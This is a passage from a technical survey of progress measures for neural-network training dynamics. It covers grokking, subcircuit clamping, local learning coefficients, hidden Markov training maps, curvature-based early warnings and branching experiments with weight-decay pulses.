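Singh and colleagues explained the delay with a simple model. Suppose that a task requires the product of three numbers, a, b and c, to equal 1, and that all three start at 0.1. For the loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

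$$(1 - abc)\,bc.$$

This rate is initially about 0.01, because changing a helps little while b and c are small. If the researcher fixes b and c at 1, the rate becomes 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, and a approaches the solution smoothly and exponentially. A plateau followed by a sudden improvement can therefore come from parts that would each be easy to learn if the others were already working.

They tested this in the transformer by *clamping*. At every training step, they replaced the output of one part of the circuit with that of a perfect version and let the rest learn as usual. They used a network with a single active head in its second layer, since one was enough to show the sudden improvement.

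| What they clamped | What still had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | A plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | A similar plateau and transition |
| All of the first layer's contribution | Matching and copying | A transition lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 iterations |
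| The first layer and copying | Matching | A nearly exponential fall in the loss |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall in the loss |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to cause the transition. One attends and copies in the first layer, one matches the repeated character, and one copies that character's label to the output. Earlier researchers had given little attention to the third because it seemed easy to learn.

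The division also explained why some data delayed the transition. Adding character classes slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. When the team clamped only the first layer, both changes slowed learning, and their effects were hard to tell apart.

An ordinary progress measure would have missed part of what clamping showed. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training, replaced the attention pattern of either the first-layer head or the induction head with a perfect one, and measured the loss. These measures correctly showed that copying was learned sooner than the other steps. But both loss curves still dropped suddenly, even though the loss for copying had fallen smoothly under clamping. In normal training, each part learns slowly until the others have developed, and perfecting the others afterwards cannot undo that delay.

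A clamped run shows how quickly a subcircuit could form if everything else already worked, but not how far it has formed in the original run. To know the state of a particular checkpoint, researchers still need a progress measure, and clamping can help them decide what to measure.

Clamping requires even more knowledge of the circuit than restricted loss does, because the researcher has to supply a perfect version of each missing part. The second layer learned more slowly when its trained first layer was copied from a network with a different seed, because networks with different seeds store the same information in different directions. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced activations instead of weights.

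They also found that deleting a component can make it look less important than it is. In a network with eight heads in the second layer, removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the other heads compensated. With that head alone, the network scored about 98%. A measure based on deleting one head at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much.

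Each training run took about seven minutes on a laptop. A clamped iteration takes roughly three times as much compute as evaluating a progress measure once, because it also updates the weights. However, the clamped networks learned in fewer iterations, which Singh and colleagues hope would keep the compute manageable for larger models.

### Separate scores for several mechanisms

Tracking a network that learns several mechanisms requires several measures. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "ab = c", where the letters stand for elements of a finite group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set, such as the numbers 0 to 4 with addition modulo 5. Each sequence assigned letters to elements differently, so the network could not learn a fixed meaning for any letter and had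 to infer the answers from the other facts in the sequence.

Most questions could be answered by more than one method. For each method, Todd and colleagues therefore built a set of test sequences that provided the facts it needed and ruled out easier methods. To test whether the network could recognise the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, they included a fact that revealed it but removed any fact the network could copy. They scored each checkpoint on 128 sequences per method.

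The skills appeared in the same order across seeds and configurations:

1. The network learned to place the equals signs and commas.
2. It learned which letters belonged to the same group. At about the same time, its score on identity questions reached about 50%.
3. It learned to copy answers from repeated facts, and then from facts with the two letters reversed. The loss dropped sharply at this stage.
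4. It gradually learned to recognise identities and to rule out impossible answers, with both scores rising together.
5. It began to combine facts through associativity, the rule that (xy)z = x(yz), but solved only about 60% of these questions by the end of training.

The model scored 50% in the second stage because only half of the mechanism had formed. One attention head raised the logits of both letters in the question, one of which is always the answer to an identity question. Choosing between them required a second head, which lowered the logit of the identity element. A score for a complete skill can therefore be an early sign that one part of the skill has formed, if researchers know how to interpret the score.

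Interventions on the trained network support some of the scores. When Todd and colleagues transferred one head's activity from a sequence with a repeated fact to a sequence without one, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head also copied answers from reversed facts, so two scores may measure the same circuit.

The scores measure behaviour on carefully chosen questions, so they can reveal a skill that is not visible in the overall loss, but they usually cannot detect a mechanism before it affects answers. They also cover only methods the researchers thought of. On questions that ruled out copying, the proposed methods could solve 84.7% on average across sequence lengths, while the network solved 87.3%. The true gap is probably larger, because the network often failed on associative questions that the proposed methods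 could solve.

### A theoretical critique and a simpler measure

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object that existing measures describe how the weights change during grokking without explaining why those changes lead to generalisation. They define a progress measure as any function of the weights and the training step that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred. This definition is weaker than the earlier ones, since test accuracy itself would satisfy it.

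In their explanation, weight decay makes the network's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, more evenly arranged. The network can then extend what it has learned to unseen pairs if its training set contains suitable examples nearby. On this view, measures such as restricted loss work because waves of a few frequencies are one sign of an even arrangement.

In place of Fourier analysis, Gu and colleagues propose the main embedding difference, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

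$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i) \rVert.$$

Here p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and φ(p) means φ(0). The measure doesn't require test data or knowledge of the key frequencies. In experiments with moduli of 47, 97, 211 and 379, it followed nearly the same course as the test loss.

That makes the MED an easily computed substitute for the test loss, but it gives no early warning because it moves at the same time as behaviour. It is also less specific than restricted loss. Halving every embedding halves the MED even if their arrangement stays the same, so ordinary weight decay can lower it. The MED also depends on which frequencies the network uses. On a circle of radius 1, consecutive numbers at frequency k are 2 sin(πk/p) apart, which for p = 113 is 0.11 at frequency 2 and 1.98 at frequency 52. Two equally good networks could therefore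 have very different values. Gu and colleagues also found that in transformers with more layers, the MED kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated violently.

The second part of their theory raises a problem for any measure that ignores the training data. For addition modulo 97, they removed a square block from the table of input pairs and trained a network on 30% of the remaining pairs. Test accuracy reached 99% when the block was about 30 numbers wide, but only 57% when it was about 60 wide. If the network in the second case answered every test pair outside the block correctly, it got only about 12% of the pairs inside the block right.

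A larger block also left fewer training examples, which may explain part of the decline. But a complete trigonometric circuit would have worked inside the block too. Computing the restricted loss separately for the missing pairs could show whether the circuit had not formed properly for them (high loss) or had formed but was overridden by leftover memorisation (low loss).

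## Variables extracted from checkpoints without knowing the circuit

Restricted loss and clamping both depend on a circuit that somebody has already reverse-engineered. Nobody has done this for most of what networks learn, so researchers also look for quantities they can compute from the checkpoints of any network. They then face the same problem as chemists studying villin, where the motion that stood out was not the one of interest.

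### Joint trajectory PCA

Essential dynamics, which Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen introduced in 1993, is the method taken most directly from protein science. It applies PCA to a molecule's trajectory and keeps the first few components, on the assumption that they capture the important features of the motion. Neuroscientists later applied PCA to several trajectories at once, and Carroll and colleagues adapted that version to training runs as joint trajectory PCA.

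They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights to do linear regression from examples. Each input sequence has one hidden vector t, called the task, and contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of eight numbers and y equals t·x plus noise. The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. They trained 24 networks from the same initial weights. The number of tasks in the training data, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network was trained on an unlimited supply.

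A network can solve this problem in two ways. Ridge regression estimates t from the examples alone:

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where X and Y contain the earlier pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise. It works for any task. The memorising solution instead averages the M training tasks, giving each a weight proportional to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is that task's squared error on the earlier pairs. Its predictions are better on the training tasks and worse on new ones.

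Carroll and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its 8,192 predictions on the same 512 input sequences, all from one task that every training set contained. They stacked the predictions from all runs into about 53,000 rows, one per checkpoint, subtracted each column's average and applied PCA. They then plotted each run as a path through the leading components and marked the positions of the two ideal solutions, which they had left out of the PCA.

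The first two components explained 27.5% of the total variance in the 24 runs. If the runs had been independent random walks, each would have moved in its own directions, and the first two components would have explained only about 7%, compared with 76% for a single centred random walk. The runs therefore shared some directions of change, as networks with the same starting weights and similar data probably would in any case.

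The first component closely followed each network's loss on the 512 sequences, so it mostly measured how far the network had developed. The second separated ridge regression from the memorising solution. It depended most on predictions made after two to four examples, where the two solutions differ clearly.

Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorising solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression. With very few tasks, the path to memorisation was direct. As the number of tasks increased, the path bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. The network trained on 128 tasks performed best on new tasks at step 14,700 of 150,000 and then got worse.

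A random walk can produce a similar bend. Carroll and colleagues treat this one as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks turned at the same time. That agreement makes the result credible, but the component gave no earlier warning than the loss did. Evenly spaced checkpoints also gave noticeably different curves from logarithmically spaced ones.

### The local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge regression as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They take the idea from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks. With n data points, the region around a solution w has a free energy of approximately

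$$n\,\ell(w) + \lambda(w)\ln n,$$

where ℓ is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. Inference favours the region with the lowest free energy. Because n grows faster than ln n, a simple but less accurate solution can be preferred at first and lose out later. Suppose that memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 20. Ridge regression then has the lower free energy until there are about 19,800 data points. If memorising lowers the loss by only 0.005, the change comes at about 42,600.

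The coefficient of a checkpoint w* is estimated by letting its weights wander nearby:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\langle \ell(w)\rangle - \ell(w^*)\right).$$

Random noise moves the weights, gradient steps push them towards low loss, and a weak restoring force pulls them back towards w*. The angle brackets denote the average loss along the resulting path. A larger nβ keeps the weights closer to low-loss regions.

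The result is roughly a count of the directions in weight space that affect the loss. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½, however steep the rise, as long as the spring is weak. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, and one that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing.

Estimates for the fully trained networks mostly fitted the explanation. With few tasks, the memorising solution had both a lower coefficient and a lower loss than ridge regression, and the networks went straight to it. Its coefficient rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed that of ridge regression around the point where the detours began. But the coefficient levelled off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. Networks with many tasks also stayed at ridge regression until training ended, although the theory predicts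 that they eventually leave it. The theory describes Bayesian inference, and it is not yet known how closely gradient descent follows it.

Researchers can also compute the coefficient throughout a run, which can reveal internal changes that tests on ordinary inputs don't detect. Hoogland and colleagues, whose results Carroll and colleagues summarise, did this for similar networks with unlimited tasks and found plateaus that divided training into stages. The network first learned to predict roughly zero for every input. The coefficient then rose considerably as the network began to use the examples. In two later stages, the coefficient fell while behaviour on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. During those stages, many weights in one part of the network collapsed to zero, and performance on extremely rare tasks got worse.

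The coefficient does not identify which change has occurred. In some of Carroll and colleagues' networks, it spiked around the time they began to move away from ridge regression. In others, which were trained on more tasks and made the same transition, the spike was weak or absent. The coefficients of nearly all the networks fell later in training, and this decline may have hidden the signal. Grokking is also harder to explain, because the generalising solution is usually simpler than the memorised one. The trade-off above does not explain a transition that lowers complexity without lowering the loss, so an explanation would have to include the theory's smaller terms.

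The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. The theory applies to minima of the loss, but a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. If the loss can still fall, the sampler may move downhill, and the estimate will reflect that slope as well as complexity. For small networks, the estimates take about one hour on a TPU, a specialised AI chip, for each run that took three to four hours to train.

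### Hidden Markov models of training

A hidden Markov model describes a system as moving between a few unobserved states, each of which produces measurements with its own average and spread. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used such models to divide training into stages. For each checkpoint they computed 14 simple metrics, including the average size of the weights, their variance and the average singular value of the weight matrices. They rescaled each metric to mean 0 and variance 1 within a run and fitted one model to many runs of the same task.

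They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The fitted model gives a "training map", a diagram of the states and the transitions that occurred between them. They made one map for each task from 40 runs with different random seeds.

In modular addition, every run began in state 1, and the runs reached low loss in state 3 by different routes. The fastest of three featured runs went there directly, as the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through other states after the norm fell by either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. Faster generalisation was therefore associated with a moderate fall in the norm soon after memorisation.

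Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and time spent there is associated with slower convergence. To find detours, they used linear regression to relate each run's convergence time to the share of its checkpoints in each state. This analysis covers completed runs and does not forecast convergence. The rescaling also uses averages from up to 1,000 checkpoints, many of which would not yet exist during a run.

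On the image dataset CIFAR-100, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same chain of states, and the weight norms rose at every transition. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and residual connections, which stabilise training, the runs took different routes. Stabilising the grokking networks greatly reduced the delay between memorisation and generalisation. The variety of routes therefore depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

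The CIFAR-100 map also shows why a state need not correspond to a mechanism. A hidden Markov model has to approximate even a smooth rise with a series of steps. For one metric that rises in a straight line over 1,000 checkpoints, a rough calculation suggests that selecting the model by BIC would give about ten states. None would be metastable, and the boundaries between them would not correspond to any event in training.

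In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models designed for research on training. They trained models on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model to the 14 metrics from the 14-million-parameter runs under all four orders. BIC and a related criterion both selected five states from a range of 1 to 20.

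All four orders shared the same map, but the models spent different amounts of time in each state, so Elgaar and Amiri conclude that data order changes how long each phase lasts without creating new phases. This conclusion covers only the phases that a five-state map can distinguish. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order produced a sharp late increase in the inequality of the output layer's singular values, while the sorted orders did not. The map has no separate state for this difference, so it could easily miss the formation of a single circuit. Sorting also changed when the models received code, scientific text and web pages, and the time spent in each phase may depend on this change rather than on the difficulty of the language.

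### Separating representation from readout

The last layer of a classifier turns an internal representation into scores for the possible answers. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write the whole network as

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x),$$

where φ(x) is the representation of input x and W is the final layer, or readout. A network could have a good representation but still perform badly because its readout is poor. Test accuracy cannot distinguish this from a failure to learn a useful representation.

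Their main measure is the critical dimension. They group the representations by correct answer and project them onto random subspaces. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which linear boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low value means the groups are easy to separate even after the projection discards most of the information.

Three other measures help to interpret it:

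- *Group geometry* describes the size and effective dimension of each group and how the groups are oriented relative to one another.
- *Probe accuracy* is the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the representation. If it is much higher than the network's own accuracy, the readout is at fault.
- *Kernel alignment* measures how closely the similarities between representations match the similarities between the correct answers. A higher value on training data than on test data means that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

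Chou and colleagues studied addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and parities of three out of 40 bits. They used simple feedforward networks and, where applicable, transformers, with three seeds each. In every combination, the critical dimension started to fall before test accuracy began to rise. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, happened before that rise.

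Representations improved gradually throughout training, which counts against a strict version of the "lazy-to-rich" account of grokking, in which a network at first changes only how it uses fixed features and begins to improve the features when it groks. Before grokking, kernel alignment was much higher on training data than on test data, and the gap closed as the network generalised. The gap was considerably smaller in comparison runs that learned without grokking.

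The test figures are more informative for early warning. Any network that memorises its training data has to separate the training answers, so the critical dimension on those data can fall without a generalising circuit. The early part of the fall also includes the period when training accuracy was still rising. At the lower end, only 5% of the fall on test data came before generalisation began, which would be hard to detect in a noisy run.

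Using several measures together can expose a misleading case of grokking. In a known example, researchers trained a network on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits after enlarging its initial weights more than fourfold. Chou and colleagues found that probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased before test accuracy rose, so the representation was getting worse. Under standard training, the delay in test accuracy and these warning signs disappeared. An accuracy curve alone would have suggested that this network was grokking like the networks that learned modular addition.

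The geometry also differed between architectures. The alignment between the groups' centres increased in feedforward networks and decreased in transformers, while the alignment between the directions in which the groups spread did the opposite. This suggests that the two architectures reach a similar result in different ways, but it does not show what either one computes.

### One dominant direction in weight space

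Researchers can also apply PCA to the weights of one run. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Yongzhong Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. The models grokked four and never generalised on the other two. Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and applied PCA to their displacement from the starting point. The first component explained 68–83% of the variance, and Xu describes the motion as essentially one-dimensional.

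Xu centred the data in this analysis, so the matching figure for a long random walk is 61%. The grokking runs, at 68% to 83%, are above that baseline. The baseline for Xu's uncentred analysis of a language model is 81%, so if Xu had not reported the centring here, the grokking percentages could have looked like pure noise.

However, exceeding the baseline shows only that the weights moved more consistently than a random walk. Weight decay alone can cause this, because it shrinks all weights in proportion and so moves them in a straight line towards zero. At Xu's main settings, it multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step. After 3,000 steps, about when addition grokked, this would shrink the initial weights by 95%. If nothing else changed the weights, the first component would explain 100% of their variance.

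The runs without weight decay are therefore an important comparison, and Xu reports that their first components also held a moderately high share. The main evidence that grokking runs are special is that their shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of random walks with matching step sizes. But random walks in so many dimensions all give nearly the same share, so a small difference can amount to many standard deviations.

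*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extended the work to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The first component held 70% to 90% of the variance in grokking runs but only 15% to 30% in runs without weight decay. Xu says that this matches the results for modular arithmetic, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the moderately high shares in the earlier paper. The shares without weight decay are also far below the 61% that a random walk would give, which might mean that the weights had settled and were fluctuating around one place.

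### Early warnings from curvature

Xu also examined whether the first component's share changes before grokking, but neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable warning. In one Dyck run, the share peaked at step 600 and then declined, 2,300 steps before the network grokked. In SCAN, it kept rising during and after grokking. Xu lists modular arithmetic with Dyck as a case of early decline, but the earlier paper reports that the share in modular arithmetic increases as grokking progresses.

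Xu's preferred signal is the commutator defect, which measures whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, the researcher updates on minibatch A and then B, and separately on B and then A. If the final weights are θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two minibatches. If the loss has no curvature, each gradient is the same before and after the other step, so D is zero. An alarm occurs when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

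In modular arithmetic, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 grokking runs at the main learning rate. It also preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs. At the slowest learning rates, about 95% of the time to grokking still remained when the alarm came.

These long warnings have limited use. In Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 for all three seeds, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm time did not predict which network would grok first.

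Xu also finds that warning time grows faster than grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 for SCAN. An alarm that always came at about the same step would produce this pattern. If it came at step 1,000, a network that grokked at step 2,000 would get 1,000 steps of warning. One that grokked at step 100,000 would get 99,000, which gives an exponent of 1.17 between the two points. The SCAN alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000.

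The defect can also give false alarms. It rose to 30 to 50 times its early value in the two operations that never generalised. In the grokking runs it rose more than 500-fold, but Xu notes that the two groups overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. The definition of D may contribute to the false alarms. Its numerator is roughly proportional to curvature times gradient size, and its denominator to gradient size squared, so if the gradients shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, D rises tenfold.

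A measure based on recent updates separated the runs better. Xu took ten consecutive changes in the weights and tracked the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. This gap fell before grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It fell in only one of 12 runs without weight decay, and that network also generalised, much later. The comparison used only the four operations that grok, so it does not test whether the gap would also fall in networks that have weight decay but never generalise. The gap also scales with the square of the update size, so updates about 6.3 times smaller would reduce it 40-fold.

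### How the variables meet the five demands

| Variable | Lead | Specificity | Sufficiency | Causal connection | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint trajectory PCA | None beyond loss on new tasks | Separated two known solutions | Fails across training sets | Untested | Shared axes for 24 runs of one problem |
| Local learning coefficient | Can change while ordinary behaviour is steady | Low | Untested | Untested | Broad, but settings need calibration |
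| Hidden Markov states | Not shown for live runs | Low | Untested | Changes to training altered the routes | Same metrics, new fit for each task |
| Critical dimension | Partial | Measures separation of answers in general | Untested | Untested | Three tasks and two architectures |
| First component of the weights | Depends on the task | Low | Untested | Evidence against a simple link | Inconsistent |
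| Commutator defect | Often long | Low | Fails early in training | Depends on the task | Three kinds of task |

Joint trajectory PCA gives the clearest example of coordinates that are insufficient to predict a network's later training. The network trained on 128 tasks came close to ridge regression and later moved towards memorisation, while networks trained on many more tasks reached the same region of the plot and stayed there. Part of the difference was in the training data, so a sufficient variable would have to take account of the data as well as the network's present outputs.

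The first principal component of the weights can miss a circuit because variance measures how far weights move, regardless of the effect, and a circuit may need only small changes in a few matrices. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues found a similar problem in the peptide KID, whose largest movements did not include its slowest process.

One of Xu's interventions supports this concern. After the networks had memorised their training data, Xu reduced the part of each gradient outside 16 leading PCA directions to a quarter of its size. This delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, though it should have caused little delay if progress towards generalisation lay mainly along those directions. When Xu favoured 16 random directions in the same way, the timing changed by fewer than 50 steps.

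## Experiments that restart, perturb or trap a training run

Xu tested the leading PCA directions by changing training partway through a run and comparing the result with an unmodified run. Researchers can learn more by restarting a checkpoint many times, with a fresh data order for each branch. The share of branches that acquire a mechanism shows how close the checkpoint was to acquiring it, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand which weights or activations matter. Chemists estimate a molecule's committor in the same way, using a method called shooting.

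### A committor for training

Let s be the complete state of a training run at some step. A workable committor is

$$q_W(s) = P(\text{a branch restarted from } s \text{ acquires the mechanism within } W \text{ steps}).$$

An estimate from repeated branches has the same sampling error as one from shooting.

A committor for training needs a deadline, which the window W supplies. A fixed final epoch would also work, but it makes checkpoints hard to compare. Suppose that a trapped network has the same chance of escaping in every epoch and takes 5,500 epochs to escape on average. At the start, its probability of escaping by epoch 10,000 is 0.84. If it is still trapped at epoch 8,000, that probability is only 0.30, although its expected remaining time to escape is still 5,500 epochs. With a window of 2,000 epochs, the probability is 0.30 at both checkpoints.

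A very long window makes q close to 1 everywhere, and a very short one makes it close to 0. Researchers don't need to choose a window in advance if they record when each branch finishes. For any window no longer than the branches, q is then the share of branches that finished within it.

Another option is to define competing outcomes and count how many branches reach each one first. In language model training, the outcomes could be stable training and divergence, in which the loss rises and does not recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) estimates the probability of divergence by repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. A run counts as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the 20 runs on clean data diverged, which is still compatible with a true probability of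 up to about 14%. Every run started from the beginning, so these probabilities apply to the training recipe. Restarting a single checkpoint 20 times would instead estimate the probability for that checkpoint.

The end state also has to be defined carefully, because a network can lose what it has learned. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained transformers on modular addition with the Muon optimiser. At all nine settings they tried, the networks generalised and later lost test accuracy. They therefore counted a network as having grokked only after five consecutive evaluations at or above 95%.

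Test accuracy can also fail to show whether the mechanism is present. Janati and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal representation at selected failed checkpoints from five runs, using only training examples. It classified 98.2% to 100% of unseen examples correctly, so the representation still contained the information needed for the task and the failure was in the readout.

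If researchers could measure the committor q, they could apply the chemists' histogram test to any progress measure. To test restricted loss, they would collect checkpoints with the same restricted loss from many runs, estimate q for each, and check whether the estimates form a single peak.

### What to redraw and what to restore

Many grokking experiments use the full training set at every step, so there is no data order to redraw. An exact copy of the checkpoint should then repeat the original run, and q can only be 0 or 1. To get a value in between, researchers have to add randomness, for example by nudging the weights, and q will depend on what they add.

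"Fresh data order" can mean reshuffling the examples every epoch or drawing one new order and repeating it. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 9,973 using 0.3% of the possible pairs. When the examples were reshuffled every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With the same examples, two fixed orders, one of them a random shuffle repeated every epoch, gave 99.5% within 660 epochs. q may therefore be near 1 for a branch that repeats one new order and near 0 for a branch that keeps reshuffling.

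The restart must also restore the optimiser's running averages. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, measured how much these averages matter in a language model with 77 million weights. They made two copies of a checkpoint, perturbed one very slightly and trained both on the same batches for 200 steps. They then divided the difference between the copies' latest updates by the size of the unperturbed copy's update. The average ratio was 0.505 when they had perturbed the weights, 0.507 when they had perturbed the running average of gradients and 0.529 when they had perturbed the running average of squared gradients. A careless restart that resets these averages to zero makes a far larger change than these perturbations did.

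The ratio varied greatly between checkpoints. After a weight perturbation of nominal size 10⁻⁵, it was 0.960 at step 2,000 and 0.039 at step 4,000. Liu and colleagues followed the copies from step 2,000 for 1,000 steps. The copies disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, but their average loss differed by at most 0.06 nats. Branches can therefore differ in many predictions without any sign that one has a mechanism the other lacks, so estimating a committor requires a test for the mechanism itself.

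Redrawing the batch order had a larger effect than any of these perturbations, with an average ratio of about 1.43. Two unrelated updates of equal size would give a ratio of √2, or about 1.41, so the copies were taking practically unrelated steps.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a protocol that would suit estimating a committor. Each branch resumes from the saved weights and optimiser averages, without a new warm-up, and receives the remaining data in a different order. The researchers shuffle the data within blocks, so that all branches have seen the same text whenever they are compared and differ only because of its order.

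### Weight-decay pulses on the plateau

In the largest branching experiment on grokking, Lin and Wang (2026, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*) raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs instead of redrawing the data. They then restored the original value and measured how much earlier or later the network generalised.

They used three tasks:

- *Parity matching*: the network receives two integers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they are both even or both odd, as opposed to one of each.
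- *Sparse parity*: the label depends on three of 50 bits.
- *Modular addition*: the network adds two numbers modulo 67.

Each pulse raised or lowered weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25. The normal values were 5.0 in parity matching, 1.5 in sparse parity and 2.0 in modular addition, so the strongest pulses changed weight decay by 5%, 17% and 12.5%, respectively.

Lin and Wang started pulses every 25 epochs, from the moment the network had fitted its training data until 1,000 epochs before it reached 95% test accuracy. At each starting point they ran ten branches, one for each pulse strength, all from the same full training state. The analysis covered 70 baseline runs and 23,926 starting points, or 239,260 branches. For each branch they calculated

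$$\Delta T = T_{\text{branch}} - T_{\text{baseline}},$$

where T is the first epoch at which test accuracy reaches a threshold such as 90%. A negative value means that the pulse made generalisation come sooner.

Early in the plateau, the shifts in generalisation time had no stable relation to the strength or direction of the weight-decay pulse. Later, stronger increases in weight decay brought generalisation forward more, and stronger decreases delayed it more. In one parity-matching run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. This consistent relation appeared between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance.

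They measured the order by fitting a straight line to the shifts from the five pulse strengths in each direction. Five values in random order give an average R² of 0.25, so they rescaled R² to make 0.25 equal zero and a perfect line equal one. The rescaled R², averaged over 30 parity-matching runs, rose during the plateau and approached one near its end. The size of the weights does not seem to explain this rise. In these runs, the overall weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau, and its small changes were almost uncorrelated with the changes in R².

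Lin and Wang also compared the solutions that the branches and the baseline reached. They took the weights of the baseline and of a branch when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and calculated the test loss at 51 points along the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. The barriers could be large for early pulses but fell towards zero for later ones, while the shifts in timing remained. Late pulses therefore had much more effect on when the network generalised than on which solution it reached. Lin and Wang compare this to a ball rolling down a valley that becomes deeper and narrower, an image the biologist Conrad Waddington used to describe the development of cells.

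The two changes need not coincide. In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the shifts became ordered. In another experiment, which penalised the absolute size of the weights, strengthening regularisation before test accuracy rose made generalisation happen earlier, but the shifts were clearly ordered by dose only close to generalisation. The test-loss barrier in that experiment was near zero for most of the plateau.

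### Selected runs and a silent restricted loss

The parity-matching networks in the main analysis are atypical. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks for 10,000 epochs, and only 177 finished with test accuracy of at least 95%. Of these, 105 also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a single, fairly sharp rise, and the analysis used the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs passed a stricter version of the same filter. The ordered maps therefore describe roughly one run in ten for parity matching and one in twenty for sparse parity. The modular-addition results are more general, because the 16 networks were not selected and their maps were particularly consistent.

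The maps also leave some branches blank. In certain parity-matching runs, many branches failed to reach 95% accuracy by epoch 40,000, so they have no finishing time. The linearity score excludes any set of five pulses in which a branch never reached 90%. But failures to generalise are informative, because they show that a small change in weight decay could still affect whether the network generalised in time.

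Parity matching is also difficult for existing progress measures. In four runs, Lin and Wang computed a version of restricted loss that keeps only the part of the output matching the correct parity pattern. This loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early in training, and the parity pattern in the last hidden layer strengthened only around generalisation. The pulse responses, by contrast, became ordered roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

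This comparison covers a single task, chosen partly because it differs from tasks with visible early progress. In Nanda and colleagues' network, restricted loss fell for thousands of epochs before the jump. The version for parity matching also uses only the output, so it could miss parts of a circuit that had formed but did not yet affect answers. Still, the comparison shows that a measure built from the correct rule can give no signal for nearly all of a plateau while the training dynamics are changing.

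### Sensitivity is not commitment

A pulse map measures how strongly the finishing time responds to a push. Where the map is ordered, the response is approximately

$$\Delta T \approx -S\,\Delta\lambda,$$

where Δλ is the change in weight decay and S is the sensitivity at that point in training. A committor measures the chance of finishing when training continues undisturbed. A network that is certain to generalise can be very sensitive to weight decay or barely sensitive at all, so neither quantity determines the other. Lin and Wang also trained on the full dataset, so every branch had a single outcome and there was no probability to estimate.

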